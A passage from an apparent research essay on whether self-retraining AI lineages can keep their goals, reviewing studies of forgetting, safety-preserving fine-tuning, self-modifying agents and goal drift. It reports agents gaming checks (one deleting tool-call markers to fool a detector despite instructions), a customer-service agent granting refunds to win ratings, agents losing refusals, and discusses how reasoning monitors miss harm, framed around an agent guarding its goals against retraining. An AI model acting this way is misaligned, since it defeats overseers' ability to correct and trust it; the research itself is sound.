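Experiments have weakened two other explanations for why RL forgets less. The first is that RL also trains on wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with two on-policy and two off-policy methods, one of each type using wrong answers. Only the on-policy methods retained old abilities well. The second explanation is that many RL systems explicitly penalize KL divergence from the starting model. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and found much the same trade-off, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

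Chen and colleagues also found that the answers can be slightly out of date. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT on them caused little or no forgetting, and accuracy on the new task was at least comparable to that of ordinary SFT. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting.

Theory helps explain why ordinary SFT does so badly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture that gives weight β to its old behaviour and 1 − β to the new. When the training data comes only from the new task, SFT has its unique optimum at β = 0, even though the model could represent both behaviours. In the simple linear model of *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), SFT damages old knowledge even when the sample answers are correct, because the model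 also fits their style.

A lineage of AIs that doesn't care about preserving its goals will still keep much of its old behaviour if it learns by on-policy RL, so a careful lineage that learns the same way is at no disadvantage when the two compete. The careless lineage gains an advantage only if it can benefit from a faster method, and it may be able to. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares SFT with RL on science questions, again using a three-billion-weight Qwen model. The model adapted to the new task faster with SFT, but RL preserved more of its internal circuits. RL also requires the model to generate its own training data, and the language-model runs in *RL's Razor* used 64 answers per question. A Pareto frontier does not show the extra time RL takes, because it plots only what each version achieved.

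Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), an older technique, involves a similar tradeoff. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. Biderman and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning in 2024 and found that it learned less new material but forgot less of what the model already knew (*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*).

### How well does KL divergence predict forgetting?

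Chen and colleagues tested the link themselves and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks. The 0.71 from *RL's Razor* is an R², so the comparable figure is 0.52 squared, or 0.27, which is a much weaker link. *RL's Razor* also fitted a curve, which can follow the data more closely than a straight line.

Pooling different tasks probably accounts for some of the gap, because the loss that accompanies a given divergence evidently varies by task. In a one-billion-weight Llama model, RL on arithmetic puzzles produced a KL divergence of 70.6 and no loss on other tasks, while SFT on instruction following produced a smaller divergence, 61.1, and a loss of 26.2 points. But the prediction sometimes fails within one task too. When the same model trained on general-knowledge questions, SFT on another model's answers produced a divergence of 48.4 and a loss of 28.9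 points, while SFT on its own earlier answers produced a smaller divergence, 39.3, but a larger loss, 34.6 points.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports mixed results for models with seven and eight billion weights. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. This is weak evidence either way, because there were only six runs for each combination of model and task. Overall, KL divergence on the new task reliably separates RL from SFT, but it is a rough guide to finer differences.

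### Learning several tasks in sequence

Most of these experiments taught a model only one new task, whereas a lineage that keeps retraining itself would go through many. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL models, which handle both images and text, on five tasks in a row: medical images, navigation, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the models were unlikely to have seen. The first number in each cell below is the model's average accuracy (%) across the tasks, measured just after it learned each one, and the second is its average at the end of the sequence.

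| Training method | 2 billion weights | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 → 35.3 | 62.8 → 40.3 | 62.6 → 42.6 |
| RL (GRPO) | 55.9 → 44.3 | 59.3 → 48.5 | 66.1 → 56.6 |
| RL (GSPO) | 64.7 → 49.9 | 70.1 → 55.9 | 69.4 → 55.6 |
| GSPO with protection (CPO) | 65.3 → 53.8 | 69.7 → 67.3 | 69.2 → 67.5 |

Training with GRPO and GSPO, two common RL algorithms, caused a good deal of forgetting, though less than SFT did. The comparison was uneven because SFT trained on answers alone, while RL let the models write out their reasoning.

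Luo and colleagues argue that earlier work measured KL divergence in the wrong place. What matters for an old task is how far the model's behaviour has moved on *that* task, and they prove a bound:

loss of reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × KL / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. KL is the average divergence per token from the old model, measured on the old model's answers to old questions. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a KL of 0.0002, the model can lose at most 0.1 in reward. With a KL of 0.02, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because the model can't lose more than that anyway. Keeping the divergence small on old tasks is therefore enough to prevent forgetting, but a large divergence doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything.

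Divergence on the new task can substitute for this only when the old and new tasks are similar enough. Luo and colleagues tested the usual penalty, which GRPO applies on the current task. It raised the four-billion-parameter model's final average from 48.5% to 52.2%. In the smallest model, it reduced learning by seven points and also lowered the final average.

This contradicts *RL's Razor* less than the title suggests. Luo and colleagues describe that paper as crediting an explicit KL penalty for RL's retention, but its runs had no penalty. *RL's Razor* also tested general abilities that the model had before the experiments began, while the table above covers skills that a model had learned a few hundred training steps earlier. Recent, briefly practised skills may be easier to lose.

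But Luo and colleagues also tested their four-billion-weight model on other benchmarks after the five tasks, and its average had fallen from 59.5% to 53.1% under GRPO. The model had these abilities before this training, so either the damage accumulates over a sequence of tasks or unfamiliar tasks cause more of it. The experiments don't settle which. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), however, robot-control models that learned a series of tasks by RL forgot little, and replacing RL with SFT brought catastrophic forgetting back.

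The last row of the table gives the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much protecting earlier learning reduces new learning. CPO, Luo and colleagues' method, marks the weights that moved most during each task and penalizes later changes to them. On the two larger models, it prevented most of the forgetting and reduced new-task accuracy by 0.3 points on one and 0.1 on the other. All the RL methods trained for the same number of steps on a given model, so slower learning might have shown up as lower new-task accuracy.

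These results cover only five tasks, and the method's inventors tuned it themselves. In the larger models, CPO adds up to 2.5% of the weights to the protected set after each task. At that maximum rate, forty tasks would protect every weight in the network if no two tasks marked the same weights. Protection was also much less effective in the smallest model, which still lost over eleven points.

Studies differ on whether size generally helps. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their SFT runs on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and found the same trade-off each time. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that larger models forget less. The two findings may be compatible, because the first compares models at equal new-task accuracy and the second at equal KL divergence. Neither provides much evidence about today's leading systems, and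 Shenfeld and colleagues call the behaviour at that scale unknown.

### Skills outside the model's repertoire

Cheap retention by RL depends on the model already giving good answers some probability. The proof in *RL's Razor* makes this exact. If the original model produces correct answers with probability p, then any model that always answers correctly must differ from it by a KL divergence of at least −log p. That is 0.7 when p is one half, 4.6 when it is 1%, and 13.8 when it is one in a million. When p is zero, no finite change is enough. (This is the divergence of the old model from the new one's standpoint, KL(new‖old), the reverse of the best predictor. In the toy task the reverse predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.)

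So a skill far outside what the model can already do does require a larger change in its outputs. RL also has little to learn from long before the success rate p reaches zero. With 64 attempts per question, a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts gets at least one right answer on about 47% of questions, while a model that succeeds once in a million attempts gets one on about one question in 15,600. When every attempt at a question fails, a method that scores answers relative to one another gets no signal from that question.

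A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that retention suffers as well. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves, and the model as a pair of bell curves that had to match them. RL moved the model's spare curve onto the new task and left the curve for old knowledge almost unchanged, while SFT drew probability away from it. But as they placed the new task further from the spare curve, RL began to forget too. When the model had only one curve, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. In this simulation, RL retained old knowledge well only when the new task was fairly close and the model had some spare capacity.

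In real models, a large change on one task need not do much damage to another. The smallest model that Luo and colleagues used began with a score of 1.7% on navigation and reached 54.8% with GRPO, helped by a reward that gave partial credit for each correct step. Its score on medical images, the task it had learned just before, fell by less than five points. Navigation held up less well, dropping to 27.8% after the geometry training that followed and finishing at 17.1%.

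If a model can't learn a skill through practice alone, it needs outside information. Ordinary SFT provides this but causes the forgetting already described. On-policy distillation is meant to avoid that forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give one copy of a model a worked example in its prompt and have it teach a copy that doesn't see the example. The student still trains on its own answers, but the teacher's guidance draws on an example the student might never have produced. They report higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT, much less forgetting, and several skills learned in sequence without any loss.

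Later results disagree about how dependable this is. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces a related method, SDPO, and reports that it learned and retained better than GRPO on programming problems. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) finds SDPO strong for specialising in one task but calls it "a fragile continual-learning signal". The method is also limited because a worked example can only help a model that understands it. An AI that needs a skill whose worked examples it can't understand has to accept larger changes from outside data. A rival with no goals to protect is most likely to learn faster in that situation.

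## Are values harder to protect than skills?

The experiments so far measured how well language models keep skills such as programming or geometry. Preserving goals poses a further difficulty, because an agent may not be able to tell whether it still has them.

Every method of protection needs some record of what to protect. Replay needs old examples, gradient projection needs gradients computed on them, and Luo and colleagues' bound applies only to a particular set of old questions. For addition, the record is a list of sums with their answers. There is no agreed list like this for values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values as systematic preferences and argues that nobody could write such a list. A person buying something weighs its price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability, and thinks of more criteria the longer they consider it. Even if the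 list were fixed at 24 criteria, nobody could reliably score a product's elegance or decide how much elegance counts against safety. People also rely on most of their values without being aware of them.

An AI with simpler goals than ours might preserve them better. It could compare its decisions in many situations before and after retraining, though this test could miss rare changes. If retraining changes what it would do in one of every 10,000 situations, a test of 1,000 random situations has less than a 10% chance of including one of them, and a test of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing them all. The rare situation may also be the important one, such as a chance to seize control of something.

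Ordinary work tends to repair damaged skills. If new training makes an agent worse at programming, its programs fail, and a reward for working programs helps restore the skill. Damage to a value may not lower any task score, in which case the same reward won't repair it. The agent may also see no reason to restore the value itself. Once Omohundro's book-lover has become a book-burner, it judges the change by its new goal and finds nothing wrong with it.

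### Self-improvement without protection

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested existing self-improvement systems before and after their AI agents improved themselves, to measure what happens to safe behaviour when nobody protects it. They call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution". In their scheme, an agent can change through its weights, its memory of past tasks, its tools, or its workflow, which is the series of steps in which it calls the underlying model.

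One of these systems, Absolute-Zero, has a single model invent coding problems and then solve them, with a Python interpreter checking the answers. The training data contains nothing overtly harmful. Shao and colleagues tested four models of 7 and 14 billion weights on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. After training, the share of safe responses had fallen in every model, by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The two models that specialised in code also received 160 requests for malicious programs. They refused about a third of these before training, but only 0.6% and 5.0% afterwards. Refusals fell most for the harmful requests closest to the skill being trained.

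| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, 7B Base | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, 14B Base | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.8% | 57.0% |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, 7B Coder | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent (computer use), 7B | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
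| Memory | SE-Agent (coding), 480B | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow (coding), 72B | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Absolute-Zero rewards a model for its own correct answers, the kind of training that preserved general abilities well in *RL's Razor*. Evidently, such training doesn't guarantee that refusals survive. But the Base models had not gone through the usual later training in refusing harmful requests, so they show little about what happens to values that developers have firmly instilled.

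SEAgent operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks based on its recent failures. Before this self-training, it refused to splice a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. Afterwards, it opened the editor and inserted the picture.

The weights never changed in the memory and workflow experiments. SE-Agent kept notes on strategies that had worked in three rounds of software repair, and the model refused far fewer requests for malicious code when given those notes. AFlow produced a workflow that makes three attempts at each problem and picks one. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and more detailed malware is more harmful. An agent's behaviour could therefore change even if its weights stay the same.

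Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. An agent in a simulated customer-service job behaved consistently for fifty rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. Shao and colleagues also wrote forty cases in which a remembered shortcut conflicted with what the customer or the business needed. Seven leading models took the unsafe shortcut 71.8% of the time on average, but never took it without memories to consult.

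The tool results are weaker evidence that values changed. Agents created or used tools insecurely in 65.5% of cases, but there is no earlier score to compare this with. Even the best model refused only 7.3% of software projects that contained hidden malicious code. A simple instruction to check for danger raised that to 69.0%, so the failure looks more like carelessness than goal drift.

Two attempts at repair worked only partly. A short round of safety training brought the 7B Base model from 59.5% back up to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Both were light first attempts, so stronger ones may do better.

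### Evolving agents and their fixed twins

Differences in an agent's behavior before and after self-modification may be due to chance, since agents rarely do the same thing twice. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the misevolution experiments on this ground and pairs every self-modifying agent with a twin that can't modify itself. The agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 task sequences, the agent first works through five tasks, during which it may revise its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills, but not its weights. It can then make no further revisions, and both twins get five more tasks that test safety.

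The experiment used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Self-modification raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the evolved agents failed on safety in 43.9% of the tests, while their twins never failed. One agent built a tool that redacted private details only when asked.

The twins' zero failure rate is largely due to how the tests were selected. Das and colleagues kept only tests that the unmodified agent had passed safely, then rewrote them to find versions that only the evolved agent would fail. Across every version they tried, the evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the twins failed 833 (24.2%). This gap of eight points is more believable than the gap of forty-four, but it may still be larger than the gap in everyday use, because the tests were rewritten to make only the evolved agent fail.

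The agents in this experiment could see how well they had completed a task but never saw their safety scores, so the feedback that improved their work gave them no reason to correct the harm. Das and colleagues made sure that each test could be completed safely, so the agents could have improved without causing harm. An agent that cared about the lost behaviour would at least have had a reason to check for it.

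Das and colleagues tried one such check, a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. On held-out examples from Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly stopped 11 of 113 safe ones. Losing about a tenth of good work would be a substantial drawback. The monitor did worst when agents used tools, catching 54.8% of harmful cases, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the defect is inside the tool it calls.

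### The alignment tax

Developers know the conflict between safety and skill mainly as the alignment tax, the general ability a model loses when it is trained to behave safely. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this tax as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, and uses gradient projection to reduce it.

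The study is about protecting capabilities from safety training, whereas an agent guarding its goals needs to protect its values from capability training. The study is still useful because it shows how much the two kinds of training interfere with each other.

Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. To find the directions to protect, they computed gradients on two small sets of general data, one about helpfulness and one about truthfulness. For comparison, they tried replay, which mixes in 10,000 general examples. The table gives the averages of their four safety tests and six general tests.

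| Training | Qwen: safety | Qwen: general | Llama: safety | Llama: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Safety training alone | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| With gradient projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

Projection cut the alignment tax from 5.1 points to 1.9 on Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 on Llama, with almost no change in average safety. Replay also reduced the tax but gave up much of the safety gain. Averages over such different tests are crude, and on Llama one of the safety scores fell from 59.4 to 45.8 under projection. Still, most of the interference was avoidable. The remaining cost was time: a supervised run took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without it, or 61% longer. (Replay took over four hours.)

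In other experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the protection was narrow. When they protected only the direction for helpfulness, Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. Protecting only the direction for truthfulness kept it at 3.2%. When they computed the directions only once, the score dropped to 1.5%, about the same as with no protection. An agent that used this method on its values would therefore need examples of each value it was protecting and would have to reuse them throughout training.

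### Keeping refusals while learning a skill

In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) taught models mathematics or database code while trying to keep them refusing harmful requests, which is the case that matters for goal preservation.

The method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), needs only one safety example, a question about bypassing safety checks paired with a polite refusal. At each training step, it computes gradients for that example and for the new task. If the two conflict, SPF finds the few strongest directions in the safety gradient, around ten for each block of weights, and removes them from the update. Otherwise, it leaves the update unchanged. In the table, "harmful" is the share of harmful requests the model complied with, and "task" is its score on the new skill. Each group of three numbers gives results for the original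 model, the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model after SPF.

| Model and new skill | Harmful (%) | Task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 1.5 / 7.6 / 0.0 | 76.7 / 84.9 / 84.7 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 23.6 / 29.4 / 1.8 | 28.5 / 51.5 / 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 12.1 / 14.5 / 0.3 | 70.6 / 80.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 1.5 / 28.5 / 0.0 | 26.4 / 98.3 / 98.0 |
| Mistral 7B, code | 23.6 / 34.5 / 4.2 | 12.8 / 85.6 / 85.1 |
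| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 12.1 / 21.8 / 1.5 | 78.3 / 99.3 / 99.2 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the middle figure for Qwen on code is 27.0%, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.)

Protection never lowered the score on the new task by more than half a point. This very small loss is the best evidence available that a model can keep a value without hindering its learning of a skill. The scores were measured after five passes through the data, so they could hide somewhat slower learning, particularly in code, where two of the models finished near 100%. The extra computation is also modest, at about 16% by Zhang and colleagues' formula with 64 examples per step and ten protected directions.

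Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that protection barely slows learning. Like the earlier estimate for gradient projection, the proof assumes that the protected directions are random relative to the new task. Their measurements contradict this assumption, because the safety and task gradients often point in opposing directions. Only their experiments, then, support the claim that protection barely slows learning.

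When new training contradicts an old value, SPF protects the value by preventing the model from learning the new lesson. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 examples of harmful answers raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 95.5%. With SPF, compliance reached only 1.9%.

SPF also strengthens the safety behaviour it is meant to preserve. After learning maths or code with SPF, all six models complied with fewer harmful requests than they had originally, and Mistral's rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8% after maths training. This would be welcome in a commercial chatbot, but for an agent trying to pass on its goals exactly, a large change in either direction is drift. A method that strengthens whatever it protects could also distort the balance between the agent's goals.

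### Are knowledge and values entangled?

A small tradeoff in six experiments doesn't settle whether values in general can be separated from what a model knows. Heylighen claims they can't. He argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from text written by people, and that these values let them focus on what is relevant. An intelligence without values would face the frame problem, with too many possibilities to consider and no way to tell which ones mattered. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, does not apply to language models.

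If Heylighen is right, a model that learns a great deal about the world might be unable to keep its values unchanged. But his argument is also a problem for the rival lineage, since an agent that lets its values decay would lose some of its sense of what is relevant. Knowledge and values learned from the same text can also still be separable afterwards. SPF changed what models could do in maths and code while preserving one value-like behaviour. Heylighen's case is stronger against an AI with no values than against one that tries to keep the values it has. He also doubts that current language models have any goals of their own to protect.

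Emergent misalignment is more direct evidence of entanglement. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code could make it misaligned in areas unrelated to code. They chose the bad examples deliberately, so their result doesn't show that training a model to program well would do the same. Milder versions of the effect do occur with harmless data. Das and colleagues cite a finding by Goel and colleagues that training a model to be more helpful can break its ability to judge which private information belongs in which setting.

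Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that safety gradients are concentrated in fewer directions than maths or code gradients, which should make safety easier to protect. They broke each gradient into perpendicular components and added up the squared sizes of the ten largest. These ten accounted for 85% to 90% of the total for safety, depending on the model, compared with 32% to 48% for maths and 32% to 40% for code.

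These findings are compatible if a few directions control a broad range of behaviour. A narrow lesson that happens to push along those directions would then have broad effects, so a little training could do a lot of damage. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise GPT-3.5. An agent that could find these directions could also protect the behaviour with little loss of plasticity. So the argument's first premise, that goals share weights with skills, can be true even if protecting goals sacrifices little plasticity.

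Finding the directions takes labelled examples. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which deals with models that screen for harmful content, describes a method that compares a model's average internal state on harmful inputs with its average state on harmless ones. Labelling is easy for requests to build a bomb, but an agent with a subtle goal would need to know which situations the goal applies to.

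### How far refusals can stand in for goals

Refusing is about the simplest value-like behaviour a model has. The request usually looks harmful, and the right response is nearly always some version of "Sorry, I can't help with that". This uniformity may be why safety gradients occupy so few directions, and why Zhang and colleagues could recover most of the main ones from a single example. A goal such as gaining influence or preserving books would affect thousands of different actions, many of them indistinguishable from ordinary work. Nobody has shown that such goals also occupy few directions.

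The failures in SEABench are closer to what an agent would have to guard against. They include disclosing a medical detail to an employer and skipping a confirmation because an earlier user had wanted things done faster. The requests that lead to such failures can look entirely harmless, and a single stored refusal would be poor protection against them.

In one respect, goals would probably be easier to protect than refusals. Training that rewards finished tasks tends to weaken refusals, because a refusal stops a task. Goals supply the tasks, so an agent that picks its own training could reward itself for success by its present goals. Practice would then reinforce those goals, to the extent that the agent could measure that success. Much of what it needed to learn would still have little to do with its goals, since a reward for working code is the same whatever the code is for.

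The half-point loss is therefore an estimate for one easily identified behaviour, in models of seven and eight billion weights, over a single round of training. For a more diffuse goal, the larger burden may be building the tests and running them after every change, which would take an agent's time and compute even if its learning hardly suffered.

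## Can an agent keep its goals outside the part that learns?

Gradient projection and similar methods protect values inside the same weights that learn new skills. An agent might avoid this conflict by keeping its goals outside those weights. It could write them down and read them before each decision, build a separate evaluator to score its plans and successors, or store them in a frozen model, whose weights are no longer trained. The rest of the agent could then change freely. If this works, the argument's first premise is false for such an agent, and a rival gains nothing by letting its own goals change.

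Keeping goals outside the part that learns is the strongest reply to the argument that preserving goals limits learning. In the simplest version, the goals are written as a page of text, which leaves every weight free to change. An evaluator uses compute each time the agent consults it, and the agent loses whatever a frozen model could have gained from more training.

### Self-improvement with a frozen model

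Recent coding agents show how far an AI can improve while its weights stay fixed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites its own program. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

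The system starts with a single agent, made of a frozen language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive too, because their descendants are sometimes excellent.

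After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The useful changes included finer control over edits and having a model choose the best of several attempts at a task. When Zhang and colleagues used the original agent to make all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, so the later gains depended on agents that had become better at modifying themselves.

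They also ran the original and evolved programs with other language models. These are the SWE-bench scores:

| Language model | Original program | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during evolution) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The improvements carried over, which is good news for a lineage that keeps its model frozen. But such a lineage would miss the gains from a better model. In the table, the same evolved program scored from 33.0% to 59.5% depending on the model, and moving to a newer Claude model added 9.5 points without any more evolution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits their system, and they suggest letting later versions rewrite their own training scripts. They froze the model because training one is expensive, not to preserve its goals. A lineage that froze its model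 to preserve its goals could improve for some time, but a rival that also retrained its model would have another way to improve.

Other systems change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't alter the procedure that selects parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make even the procedure for self-modification editable. This widens the search for improvements but leaves fewer fixed parts where an agent could keep a goal.

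### Misleading a fixed evaluator

The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark works as a separate evaluator because it stays the same while the agents change. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the system evolve agents that didn't make up tool calls. Given a very long prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its results, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything.

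To detect fake tool calls, the researchers had the program add markers whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent that never did this and used tools in every call would score 2.0. One agent legitimately reached 1.67, partly by removing the imaginary calls from its output. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications. Despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, it had deleted the code that added them, so the model could still invent tool calls without being detected.

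The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. In this case the agent changed the evidence that the evaluator relied on, without touching the evaluator itself.

A goal stored as a formula has the same weakness. Suppose an agent that loves books has a formula that learning can't change, which ranks plans by how many books will exist afterwards. The formula relies on forecasts from a part of the agent that does learn. If retraining leads that part to predict, wrongly, that burning a library will double the number of books, the formula will rank burning the library first. Locking the forecaster as well would prevent this, but the agent would then stop learning about the world.

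### Interpreting a written goal

An agent has to interpret a written goal, and retraining can change how it does so. If the book-loving agent stores the sentence "preserve books" and retrains itself, the new version may take "preserve" to include scanning a book and pulping the original. The wording of the goal is the same, but the agent now does things that its earlier version would have tried to stop.

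The agent could keep an old copy of itself to interpret the sentence. That copy would read the sentence as before, but its understanding would be out of date, and it might be unable to judge a plan that involved unfamiliar technology. A toy simulation in Shkolnikov's *Artificial Id* (2026) shows how a frozen component can go wrong. Simple controllers steer a simulated bacterium, and those that stay near food survive longer and leave more copies. Halfway through one experiment, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right signals from the food sensor. A frozen controller kept applying its old rule and steered away from the food, while a population that could still adapt found a new rule. The experiment froze a skill rather than an interpreter of goals, but an interpreter also relies on signals whose meaning can change.

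Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that fixed parts can keep an advanced AI's goals from changing. He expects the adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones, and notes that an AI could persuade or bribe people or other AIs to change what it cannot change itself. These objections are strongest against restrictions that someone else imposes. An agent that wants to keep its goals has no reason to bribe anyone to alter them, although a successor whose goals have already shifted might have one.

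Storing goals separately still leaves less to protect. The agent has to preserve only its understanding of one statement, rather than whatever in its weights produces the right behaviour in thousands of situations. Most retraining probably leaves a model's understanding of ordinary words intact. But the agent also has to keep acting on the statement, and experiments show that agents can fail to do so even when their weights never change.

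### Goal drift in language-model agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had written instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Every quarter the model could trade stocks, and no stock served both goals. The researchers then pushed the model towards the opposite goal with news stories and with emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never told it to change its goal.

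They measured drift in purchases by comparing each run with a run that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on goal-aligned stocks without pressure − share spent on them with pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. A rise counts as zero drift. The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each run.

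When the instructions simply stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding two sentences to say that this was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

The emphatic wording was less reliable when the model had to pursue profit for a while, as a means of cutting emissions later, and then switch. The longer it had pursued profit, the more it drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters. At the other extreme, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though in the hardest condition it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks it should have. Across all the models, drift was larger in what they failed to sell than in what they bought.

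To find out why a long detour had this effect, Arike and colleagues replaced it with a single meaningless message of the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then replaced the models' past answers with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these answers. The models seem to have been copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

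Newer models resist the same pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. They then gave the newer models the original instructions and the full record of 30 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had run the fund and drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted even further. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version with a 32-quarter detour. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the investments they had inherited.

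In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters and then changed its instructions to call for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, so the written goal did not determine what these two models pursued. Habit preserved an old goal here despite new instructions, but it could just as well preserve bad behavior that goes against the original instructions.

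A lineage that passes its working notes to each successor could therefore pass on drift too. It could protect the goal by starting each successor with a clean record and only the written goal, but the successor would lose any useful lessons in the notes. The risk also varies with the task. When Menon and colleagues had models sort patients in a simulated emergency room, and gave them GPT-4o mini's record from a run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Both studies used goals from a prompt, a choice between two opposites and, in most tests, messages written to cause drift, so they provide little evidence about goals that a model acquired in training.

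### When self-modification damages learning

The argument assumes that an agent free to change anything will learn faster than one that restricts itself. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show how that freedom can impair learning. In their model, an agent changes itself whenever the change raises its utility on the limited evidence it has. Such a change can also weaken the conditions under which the agent can learn from data at all, a conflict they call the utility-learning tension.

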